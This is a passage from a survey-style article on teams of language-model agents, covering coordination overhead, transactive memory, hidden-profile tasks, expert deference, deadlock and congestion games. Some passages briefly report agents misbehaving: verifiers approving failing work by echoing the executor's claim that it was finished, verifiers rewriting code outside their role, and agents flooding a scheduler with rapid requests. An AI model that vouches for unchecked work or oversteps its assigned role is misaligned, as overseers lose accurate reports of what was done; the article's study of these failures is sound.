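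The team had a serious design fault, however. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less than 28 points. Still, a single agent can't make this mistake, because the tool descriptions are in the same context as its plan.

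### Fixed and self-chosen assignments

The experiments of Mieczkowski and colleagues show in more detail where the time and tokens go. Their teams ran on models from around the start of 2026 and, as described earlier, typically beat a single agent only when the subtasks were assigned in advance. Each subtask was a single Python function in its own file, with its own tests. When subtasks were assigned in advance, a program gave any chain of dependent functions to one agent and distributed the rest among the agents in turn.

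Agents that chose their own work edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that a teammate had finished, and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. A median of 19 tests failed along the way, compared with 4 under fixed assignments. In one run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

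Agents with nothing to do kept using tokens. One agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. In another run, 45% of an agent's replies, including offers of help and congratulations to the teammate doing the work, led to no progress. On the most serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speed-up of 1.13. When agents chose their own subtasks, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

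A team of agents can be large enough to help and still use many tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, the overhead of coordination outweighed the savings from dividing the work.

A drawback of fixed assignments is waiting for stragglers, agents that take much longer than the others and hold up everyone who needs their work. The slowest agent in a round took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds longer with self-chosen ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the smaller gap with self-chosen assignments to agents being free to pick up work that a slower teammate had not finished. This advantage did not make up for the conflicts, and teams with fixed assignments were still faster overall.

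The experiment compares a good plan with no plan, so it doesn't show that teams do better with an orchestrating agent. The program knew every dependency in advance and used no tokens, whereas an orchestrating agent would have to discover the dependencies and spend tokens on planning. The experiment may also understate the difference, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that failed to finish in time and left out those that never did. All 91 repeats were in teams whose agents chose their own work.

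### Team structure and access to information

A team of agents often gets more information than the single agent it is compared with. It has more context windows and may make more tool calls and read more documents. If the team performs better, the extra information could be the reason. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, credit this objection to Ao and colleagues and apply it to most published comparisons.

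In a search for software flaws that Anthropic described in August 2026, coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token as independent agents. That advantage disappeared in the core directories, the only places where the independent agents were told to look.

Coordination may still have helped, since the agents in the team chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Both searches found the same 12 flaws, but the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Running both searches would therefore be a good way to find as many flaws as possible. The task was also easy to share, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't harm the others' work. The model mattered a great deal too, as a coordinating team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, compared with 266 for the team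 on Claude Mythos Preview.

Teams also get more attempts at a question than an agent that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies for this unequal comparison. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before the debate reached 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered accuracy. Across the nine studies, 123 team results beat a single attempt, but 53 of them did not beat a baseline that also had several attempts.

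This makes sense when every agent starts from the same prompt, because discussion can't add information that the agents didn't already have. It only uses more computation, and voting is often a better use of it. The argument doesn't apply when agents have different evidence, for example because they have read different parts of a codebase. Much of the evidence against teams comes from debates over a shared question, so it is weaker evidence about teams that divide up a large job.

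Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to hold information constant by giving five team structures the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template. Each team forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.181, and none of the ten pairwise differences was significant in their main test. Token use differed by a factor of 3.6. Averaging the independent forecasts of three agents scored 0.159 and cost $0.10 per question, while an orchestrator with specialists scored 0.162 and cost $0.31.

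The experiment used only a hundred questions, too few to rule out modest differences, and had no single-agent baseline. Still, it suggests that on this kind of task, the choice of structure can affect cost much more than it affects answer quality.

The objection weakens the case for teams more than the case against them. Kim and colleagues gave all their systems the same tools, but agents decide how much to look up. The finance teams may have won partly by reading more filings. If so, a single agent with a larger allowance might have caught up. Extra information can't explain why teams did so badly on PlanCraft, where every agent could see the same inventory and the single agent needed only a few steps.

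### Newer models

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues tested their regression on frontier models that they had left out of the fit, but on only one benchmark. Its predictions of team success were off by 6.1 percentage points on average. The test-machine teams described earlier ran on newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and still did worse than a single agent.

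Better models could make teams of agents more or less worthwhile. They may write clearer messages and waste fewer turns, which would reduce the overhead of coordination. But they also solve more tasks alone, which leaves less for a team to add. If both happen, teams will be most useful on jobs that are too large for one context window or that divide into parts with few dependencies.

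## Knowing which team member knows what

When a team divides up a job, its members learn different things. An agent that has read the payment code can answer questions about it, while its teammates would have to read the code themselves or guess. Asking usually takes less work than reading, as long as the teammates know whom to ask. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, to explain how people in groups draw on what the others know.

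### How transactive memory works

In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) describes three processes. Members learn who is expert in what (directory updating), pass new information to the relevant expert (information allocation), and use the directory to work out whom to ask when they need information (retrieval coordination).

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla run a small company. Ada handles contracts, Ben handles the servers and Carla handles the customers. A letter arrives about a software licence, and Ben passes it to Ada without learning the details. A month later, Carla needs to know when the licence expires, so she asks Ada. If the company has 300 such facts, divided evenly, each person has to remember 100 facts and two directory entries, which record what each of the other two handles, instead of all 300.

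Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested the idea on work groups in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, people who had trained together worked in the same groups, and people who had trained alone worked in new groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

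Members of those groups also knew each other better, which could explain the result. Liang and colleagues therefore studied videotapes of the groups at work and concluded that joint training helped mainly by building transactive memory. In a later experiment, people who had trained alone did a team-building exercise with their new group but still did worse than groups that had trained together, so familiarity alone is a poor explanation.

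Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure transactive memory with a questionnaire that the management scholar Kyle Lewis published in 2003. According to UC San Diego's summary, team members rate 15 statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover specialisation (whether members know different things), credibility (whether they trust each other's knowledge) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly). These are signs of a transactive memory rather than the directory itself, so a team could score well on coordination because its work is easy. Lewis and Herndon (2011) discuss this gap between the measures and the concept. They define transactive memory as a shared division of the mental work of storing, retrieving and communicating information.

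### Stale directories and busy experts

A wrong directory of who knows what can be worse than none. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) gives the example of a couple in which one partner has always remembered the directions on trips. If the other partner starts remembering them too, both may memorise the same turning, or each may leave it to the other.

They tested this on 59 dating couples. Each participant sat with either their partner or a stranger from another couple. Without talking, each pair studied 64 facts from seven categories, such as food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs which person should remember which categories and gave the others no such instructions. Afterwards they tested each person alone and counted the facts that at least one member of the pair recalled.

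| Pair | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Couples did better than strangers when no categories were assigned, although the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test. When categories were assigned, couples did clearly worse than strangers. Wegner and colleagues think the assignment interfered with a division of labour that the couples already had and the strangers did not.

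Directories also take effort to maintain. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how through people's AI agents, this effort is the main reason transactive memory has not spread beyond small, stable teams. The directory goes out of date and people stop using it. There is less evidence about this decline than about how directories form, partly because, according to *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, researchers tend to measure transactive memory once instead of following it over time.

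An agent can lose expertise faster than a person can. If the software truncates an agent's history to fit its context window, the agent may lose the file that made it the expert, while the directory still lists it as the expert. The file may also change after the agent reads it. In either case, a teammate who follows the directory could get a confident but wrong answer.

Even an accurate directory can create a bottleneck. In the simulated groups of *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory*, knowing who knew what shortened response times and improved decisions. But this works only if the expert has time to answer. Suppose Ada can answer ten questions an hour and her colleagues send twelve. After eight hours, sixteen questions are waiting, and the next person to ask will wait more than an hour and a half. A better directory could make the delay worse by sending her questions that people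 used to answer for themselves.

A company can train a second expert, but then two people have to learn the same things, which is the duplication that transactive memory avoids. Agents can avoid repeating the learning by forking, because a forked copy starts with the original's full history. Two copies can answer questions at once, though this uses more tokens. They also have to share what they learn after the fork, or their knowledge will soon differ slightly.

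### Hidden profiles

Knowing which member to ask doesn't help a team that doesn't realise it needs to ask. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, where a group must make a decision, the facts everyone shares favour the wrong choice, and facts held by single members reveal the right one.

Suppose a committee of four has to choose between two job candidates, and every strength counts equally.

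| Candidate | Strengths that all four members know | Strengths that only one member knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 (one per member) | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each member knows two of A's strengths and three of B's, so all four prefer B, although A is better. If one member mentions their private fact, the other three see a tie. Once three members have shared theirs, everyone can see that A is ahead.

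The private facts are unlikely to come up by chance. If n people know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, the group hears it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, the committee hears a fact that all four know 76% of the time and a private fact 30% of the time. The chance of hearing at least three of the four private facts is about 8%. In practice the problem may be worse, because people who already favour B have little reason to bring up A's strengths.

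Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. They asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the facts, more than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the facts to form a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Members mostly discussed facts they all already knew, and the discussions tended to reinforce their first impressions.

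Anthropic ran a similar test on AI agents in August 2026. Groups of four copies of a model discussed a decision between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other models. The decisions were easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time. A group that decided by a single coin toss would have been right half the time, more often than the groups of any model except Mythos 5.

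Anthropic says performance rises with model intelligence, but Mythos 5 beat the next-best model by about 50 percentage points, which looks more like a jump than a steady rise. This result suggests that hidden profiles are not a permanent obstacle for agents, but one model is too little evidence to show what caused the jump.

Agents could get better at hidden profiles just by believing whatever a teammate tells them, which would be dangerous if the teammate were wrong. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

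Anthropic warns that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently learn to trust a lone colleague with good evidence and still notice a liar.

### Identifying an expert and using one

A team can fail to benefit from an expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't listen. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. Four agents each gave an answer, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. The experimenters sometimes told the team which agent was the expert and sometimes did not.

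In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about each item. The error was the sum of the differences between each item's rank in the team's list and its rank in NASA's. Teams that didn't know who the expert was had an average error of 25.1, compared with 25.4 for teams that knew and about 15 for the expert alone. Knowing who the expert was made no real difference, and the whole gap of more than 10 points came from failing to use the expert's knowledge.

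Discussion did not in itself increase the team's error. When all four agents received NASA's reasoning, the error was 16.2, about the same as one expert's.

The transcripts suggest that the teams compromised too much. In one discussion, the expert said a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap between team and expert) and better when non-experts deferred more (−0.44). The pattern was the same on an election task modelled on the one by Stasser and Titus, and similar but not statistically significant on a task about survival at sea.

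Compromise also explains why larger teams fell further behind their expert. If the expert ranks an item 13th and three others rank it 5th, their average is 7th. If seven others rank it 5th, the average is 6th. Averaging dilutes a saboteur's opinion in the same way, and teams with one agent trying to ruin the ranking did only slightly worse than teams without one.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is the main bottleneck, more than identifying it. Their results on five standard benchmarks fit this conclusion less well. On these benchmarks, each team combined different models, and the expert on each question was whichever model did best on it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is for a team that always picks the expert's answer.

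| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told the expert | Team told the expert | Always picking the right member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

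On Humanity's Last Exam, teams that did not know who the expert was scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the 47.5% they could have reached. Teams that knew scored 36%, a loss of about 24%. The study's summary mistakenly reports losses of up to 41.1% for teams that knew. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams who the expert was closed more than half of the gap, so identifying the expert was the larger problem there.

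Naming the expert also raised the teams above their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A real team could rarely do this, because the experimenters used the correct answers to identify the expert on each question. The survival and election tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two old, small models, so newer agents may compromise less. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they did not compare these models with ones that lack this training.

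### When it is clear who has the information

Two benchmarks remove the need to find an expert and still show large losses. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the data for a computation equally among 2 to 100 agents, so no agent is a specialist. To find the largest number overall, for example, the agents have to compare the largest number from each share.

The tests covered 30 tasks and three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average success rate of 36.9%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a single agent that had all the data solved 80% of the most interconnected tasks at the smallest data size, while a team of two solved 41%.

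Agents sometimes fail to combine the information they have, and sometimes answer before they have all of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues emphasize the first problem, arguing that agents exchange information well but can't combine it. In the runs they classified, 28.6% contained an agent that had received all the data and still miscalculated, but 37.2% contained an agent that answered too early, in one case after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Agents in a clinic experiment, described in a later section, also didn't act on facts they held.

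*Silo-Bench* also offers some evidence about the busy expert. On simple tasks, teams often sent everything to one agent unprompted, and this worked well. On the most interconnected tasks, a self-appointed leader made the team perform worse because it received more data than it could process. It became a bottleneck for the same reason as Ada, although it was collecting information rather than serving as an expert.

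*TeamBench*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents pass on important information when they hand over work. A planner reads the full requirements but can't change code. An executor writes the code but sees only a short brief, and a verifier checks the result against the requirements. The operating system enforces these limits, so the executor has to rely on the planner for anything missing from the brief.

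On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, such as names and values that the solution needed. Only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The 24% figure understates how much of the information the executor used, since an executor can meet a requirement without repeating its wording. Still, information was probably lost more often after the planner sent it than before.

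When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Although they had the full requirements, some repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished instead of checking it. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a verifier. Knowing that a teammate is responsible for a task is therefore a poor reason to trust the result, unless the teammate has also shown that it does the task well.

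Kim, Kim and colleagues compared the enforced roles with roles that agents were only instructed to follow. Success rates were similar, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with instructions alone and 72 times with enforcement. A team's directory may therefore list one agent as the author of code that another has rewritten.

### Written directories for agents

A directory can help only with failures that come from not knowing something about a teammate. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 records of agent teams with coordination failures and found 39 in which an agent clearly failed to account for a teammate's role, knowledge or intentions. In one, a supervising agent worked with account passwords when the agent in charge of Spotify needed an access token. That share, 16%, is a rough guide at best, because 217 of the records came from a single framework and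 others were too ambiguous to count.

Some designers have built a directory of who knows what into the software. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMA-Mem, a system that keeps a profile of each agent's specialities, past collaborations and success rate on each type of task. The system uses these profiles to assign roles and updates them after every task. It also stores records of past tasks and general procedures drawn from them.

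Wu and colleagues tested the system with four models on coding, research and database tasks. Teams using it had a higher average score than teams without memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, typically by about one point, and a slightly lower score in the other. They didn't test the profiles separately, so the gain may come entirely from the stored procedures. In one comparison, agents with private memories did slightly better than agents that shared one memory, perhaps because a procedure that suits a programmer can mislead a tester.

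Other systems use the term transactive memory differently. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a running summary of the discussion, including hints about who is expert in what. On a set of mathematics problems, the summary raised one model's score from 76.4 to 81.9 but lowered the scores of two others, one by more than six points. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), agents search a library of other agents' past work. This improved their performance and saved steps, but the library shows an agent how others solved a problem, not whom to ask.

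The most direct test of a directory comes from another part of the study by Pappu and colleagues. In one version of the election task, each of the four agents had private facts about one candidate, and the experimenters told some teams which agent had facts about which candidate. Those teams had an average error of 3.8, compared with 5.0 for teams that weren't told. A single agent with all the facts averaged 2.6, so the directory closed about half the gap. In the equivalent version of the Moon task, the error fell only from 30.1 to 29.4. With 30 runs per condition, the first result is encouraging but not conclusive. A directory probably helps more when the team needs to bring out a missing fact than when it has to settle a disagreement.

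### How far the comparison with people holds

Agents and people look most alike in hidden profiles, where discussion in both groups favours what everyone already knows. In a 1995 study of human groups, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found that members brought up more of their private facts when everyone knew who was expert in what. The election result suggests that the same remedy may help agents.

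People and agents seem to differ more in what they do with an expert's opinion. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was. They didn't run human teams themselves, so the contrast depends on studies with different procedures. If the contrast holds, a directory may be enough for people, but agents may also need an instruction to defer to the expert. On the Moon task, an automatically optimised prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own 13.6.

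Agents can also receive a complete directory before they start. Human teams usually build theirs through experience, but they can also benefit from receiving one in advance. In 2000, Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky gave groups written rankings of their members' skills before the groups built radios, and these groups did better even though their members had not trained together. Agents have a greater advantage in keeping the directory current, because software can update it from the record of each task. The record has to identify which agent actually did the work, and an agent's assigned role is not enough to establish this, since the verifiers rewrote their teammates' code.

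## Deadlock and overload when agents claim a resource at once

Agents that know exactly what their teammates can do may still interfere with each other if they all claim the same resource at once. This can cause a deadlock, in which each agent holds something another needs and none can proceed, or an overload, in which requests arrive faster than the resource can serve them. Both problems long predate AI agents, and engineers have standard remedies for them.

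### The dining philosophers

The standard illustration of deadlock goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each then waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding and won't put down before eating, so nobody ever eats. Two coding agents can get stuck the same way if one locks a configuration file and waits for the test machine while the other holds the test machine and waits for the file.

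In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. Removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | At the table | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one philosopher can hold a fork | Give each agent its own copy |
| Holding while waiting | A philosopher keeps one fork while waiting for the other | Let agents claim everything they need at once, or nothing |
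| No forced release | Nobody can take a neighbour's fork | Put a time limit on holding |
| Circular waiting | Each philosopher waits for the next one around the table | Make everyone claim resources in the same order |

A fixed order prevents deadlock because someone can always proceed. Suppose the forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The philosopher holding the highest-numbered fork in use either has both forks already or needs a higher-numbered one, which must be free.

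Under this rule, four of the philosophers reach left first, and the one between forks 5 and 1 reaches right. That one difference prevents deadlock, which occurs only if all five are holding the fork on the same side.

### Language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to five language models from 2025 in *DPBench*. Each philosopher was a separate copy of the same model. At each of up to 30 steps, it could reach for its left or right fork, put down what it held, or wait. In the default version, the philosophers couldn't communicate and were told to avoid deadlock but not how. An episode counted as a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and no philosopher held two, or if time ran out without progress.

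| Model | Deadlock when acting at once | 95% interval | Deadlock when taking turns | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 60.0% | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% | 30 |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% | 30 |

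Every model deadlocked more often than random play, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The deadlock rate exaggerates how badly some models did, because philosophers could still put their forks down after the episode had counted as a deadlock. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 produced more meals than random play.

Two models stalled even when the philosophers took turns. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 36% of its moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and its philosophers often held one fork each until time ran out. Turn-taking was also slow for the models that never deadlocked. With GPT-5.2, the philosophers ate about 3.5 meals in total over 30 steps, compared with 13 when they all acted at once.

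Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.585 |
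| Prompt to wait sometimes before reaching | 0% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.111 |

One round of messages probably fails because all five philosophers announce their plans at the same time and can't revise them in response to the others, as they can with three rounds. Under the rule in the last prompt, even-numbered philosophers were to reach right first and odd-numbered ones left, so they could never all hold the fork on the same side. This rule produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition but distributed them very unequally.

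Most of these changes were tested in only 20 episodes each, so a measured deadlock rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The larger table's benefit also comes partly from how deadlock is defined. An episode usually counts as a deadlock only when every fork is taken, which is less likely with ten forks. Even with random play, the deadlock rate fell from 13.3% to 0% at the larger table.

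Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The Gemini results show that the protocol matters greatly, but the model matters too. Under the same default protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini, and their intervals did not overlap.

### Overload and waiting times

In a deadlock the resource sits idle, while in an overload it may be working as fast as it can. Queues also become long well before demand reaches capacity. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one machine processes them at an average rate of μ an hour, with job lengths that also vary at random. The mean time a job spends in the system, including its own processing, is

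W = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose a resource can handle 10 jobs an hour. If 8 jobs arrive each hour, each takes half an hour on average, including waiting time. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two hours, so an increase in demand of less than a fifth makes jobs take four times as long. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps getting longer. The same is true of work that waits for a human reviewer.

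The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently, but waits are longer when agents submit jobs at the same time. Suppose a machine receives eight jobs each hour, and each takes exactly six minutes. If the jobs arrive evenly spaced, each is finished six minutes after it arrives. If they arrive at random, the mean time from arrival to completion is 18 minutes, and if all eight arrive on the hour, it is 27 minutes.

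Agents can also create extra demand by asking repeatedly. In one Anthropic experiment, a system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, which is more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job. The agents, which had no other means of coordinating, set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. Asking more often makes an agent more likely to ask just as a slot opens, but when every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the system has more requests to handle. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it isn't clear how much capacity was lost.

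Overload can also end an agent's work. In April 2026, Owusu Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven Claude Code agents that all reached the model through one account. Three stopped working when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. In response, they built *HiveMind*, a scheduler for agents' requests to a model. It is unrelated to the proposal of the same name for sharing know-how. They say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all eleven running, but they don't report testing this.

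### Copies of one model

Both problems are worse when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choice at the same time. For example, the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name had all started at once. In another Anthropic experiment, each agent in a group was free to build anything impressive. More than half of them, even though they could communicate, chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

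If two agents run the same model with the same input and the same random numbers, they have to make the same choice. This is the starting point of *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026). But randomness alone may not be enough. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate how often it can work. If N agents choose independently, with the same probabilities, among K targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

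(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Two agents choosing among eight targets will pick different ones at most 87.5% of the time, and five agents choosing among five time slots will all pick different ones at most 3.8% of the time. Agents reach these limits when they are equally likely to choose each option, and do worse when they favour one.

In one test, two copies of a model had to collect eight balls without communicating, and could take a ball only if exactly one of them reached for it. With the model's randomness turned off, they never finished. After each collision, both changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels didn't specify which agent should take which ball.

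A prompt that asked each agent to work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part that matched its role did help. Across the full benchmark, which also included targets that agents had to take together, this prompt raised success to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for a prompt to predict the other agent's move. Identical reasoning helps here because the agents are likely to arrive at the same division.

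Stronger models can sometimes avoid conflicting choices without help, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. When the players had to choose different actions to win, several small open-weight models did almost as badly as possible, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. The experimenters left these two models out of games with four or more agents because of cost.

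Larger groups of recent models still make the same choice at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave sixteen agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In all 12 groups of GPT-6 Luna agents that saw a shared report of the previous round's requests, all sixteen agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. The jobs finished sooner without the report.

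In another version, server A had been down, and the nine agents with unfinished jobs learned that it was working again. They had one round left, in which the servers could complete eight jobs. If all nine agents chose A, only six jobs would be completed. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 0.74, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to the smaller server and completed an average of 4.9 jobs.

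### People and agents in congestion games

Choosing among servers is an example of what economists call a congestion game, in which each option gets worse as more players choose it. In the El Farol problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if no more than 60 come. A forecast that everyone shares can't be right; for instance, if everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

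When people choose whether to use a limited resource, the number who use it is often close to the right number on average, but not stable. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) summarises 1998 experiments by Rapoport and colleagues in which players decided whether to enter a market with limited room. Total entry came close to capacity, even though individual choices remained hard to predict. *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour* (2007), by Selten and colleagues, found something similar for traffic. Groups of 18 people chose repeatedly between a main road and a side road, which would be equally fast with 12 people on one and 6 on the other. The averages were very close to this split, but the numbers fluctuated until the end.

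*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites other human experiments, by Chmura and Pitz, in which attendance was less orderly, oscillating and often reaching extremes. Mori and Johnson also ran an El Farol game with three or four AI agents, using models from 2025 and earlier. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. If each agent had requested the resource at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, demand would have exceeded capacity in 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up.

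This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the game rewarded them for guessing correctly rather than for preventing overload. An agent that stayed away scored a point whenever the others overcrowded the resource. If all the agents randomised so that going and staying away had the same expected score, overload would occur in 50% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in about 57% with four agents and two places. The smaller models' overload rates were therefore close to what the incentives would produce. The larger models overloaded the resource more often, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled.

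People and agents may respond differently to information about crowding. In the road experiment, fluctuations were slightly smaller when people learned the travel times on both roads rather than only their own. Some people switched after a slow trip, while others switched after a fast one, apparently because they expected their road to fill up. These different reactions spread people across the two roads. But in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), a group of ten copies of a small model did worse at El Farol when they could see more of each other's past choices. The shared report of requests likewise made the copies of GPT-6 Luna switch together. These experiments differ in too many ways to prove a general contrast, but they make it risky to assume that publicly displaying queue lengths will spread out demand from identical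 agents.

### Turn-taking and time limits

Turn-taking is guaranteed to prevent deadlock only if each turn lasts until the agent has finished with everything it claimed. If each of the five philosophers picks up one fork per turn, they can all take their left forks in five turns and deadlock. Short turns still help, because later philosophers can see what earlier ones took. If a turn lasts for a whole meal, deadlock is impossible, but only one philosopher eats at a time, even though the table has enough forks for two. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested only short turns, with the mixed results described above.

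A lease is a lock with a time limit, so it frees a resource even if the agent holding it crashes or forgets about it. For example, an agent might have a lease to edit a file until 10:15. If it needs more time, it asks for an extension before then. Otherwise, the lease expires and the next agent can take the file. Leases would have helped with the locks that Cursor's agents failed to release.

The first agent may only have been slow, and could return at 10:20 and overwrite its successor's work. To prevent this, the system can give each new lock a higher number and reject any edit that carries an old one. Time limits are also hard to choose for agents, since one step may take a few seconds and the next many minutes. No one seems to have directly tested time limits on locks in teams of language-model agents.

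### Randomised waiting

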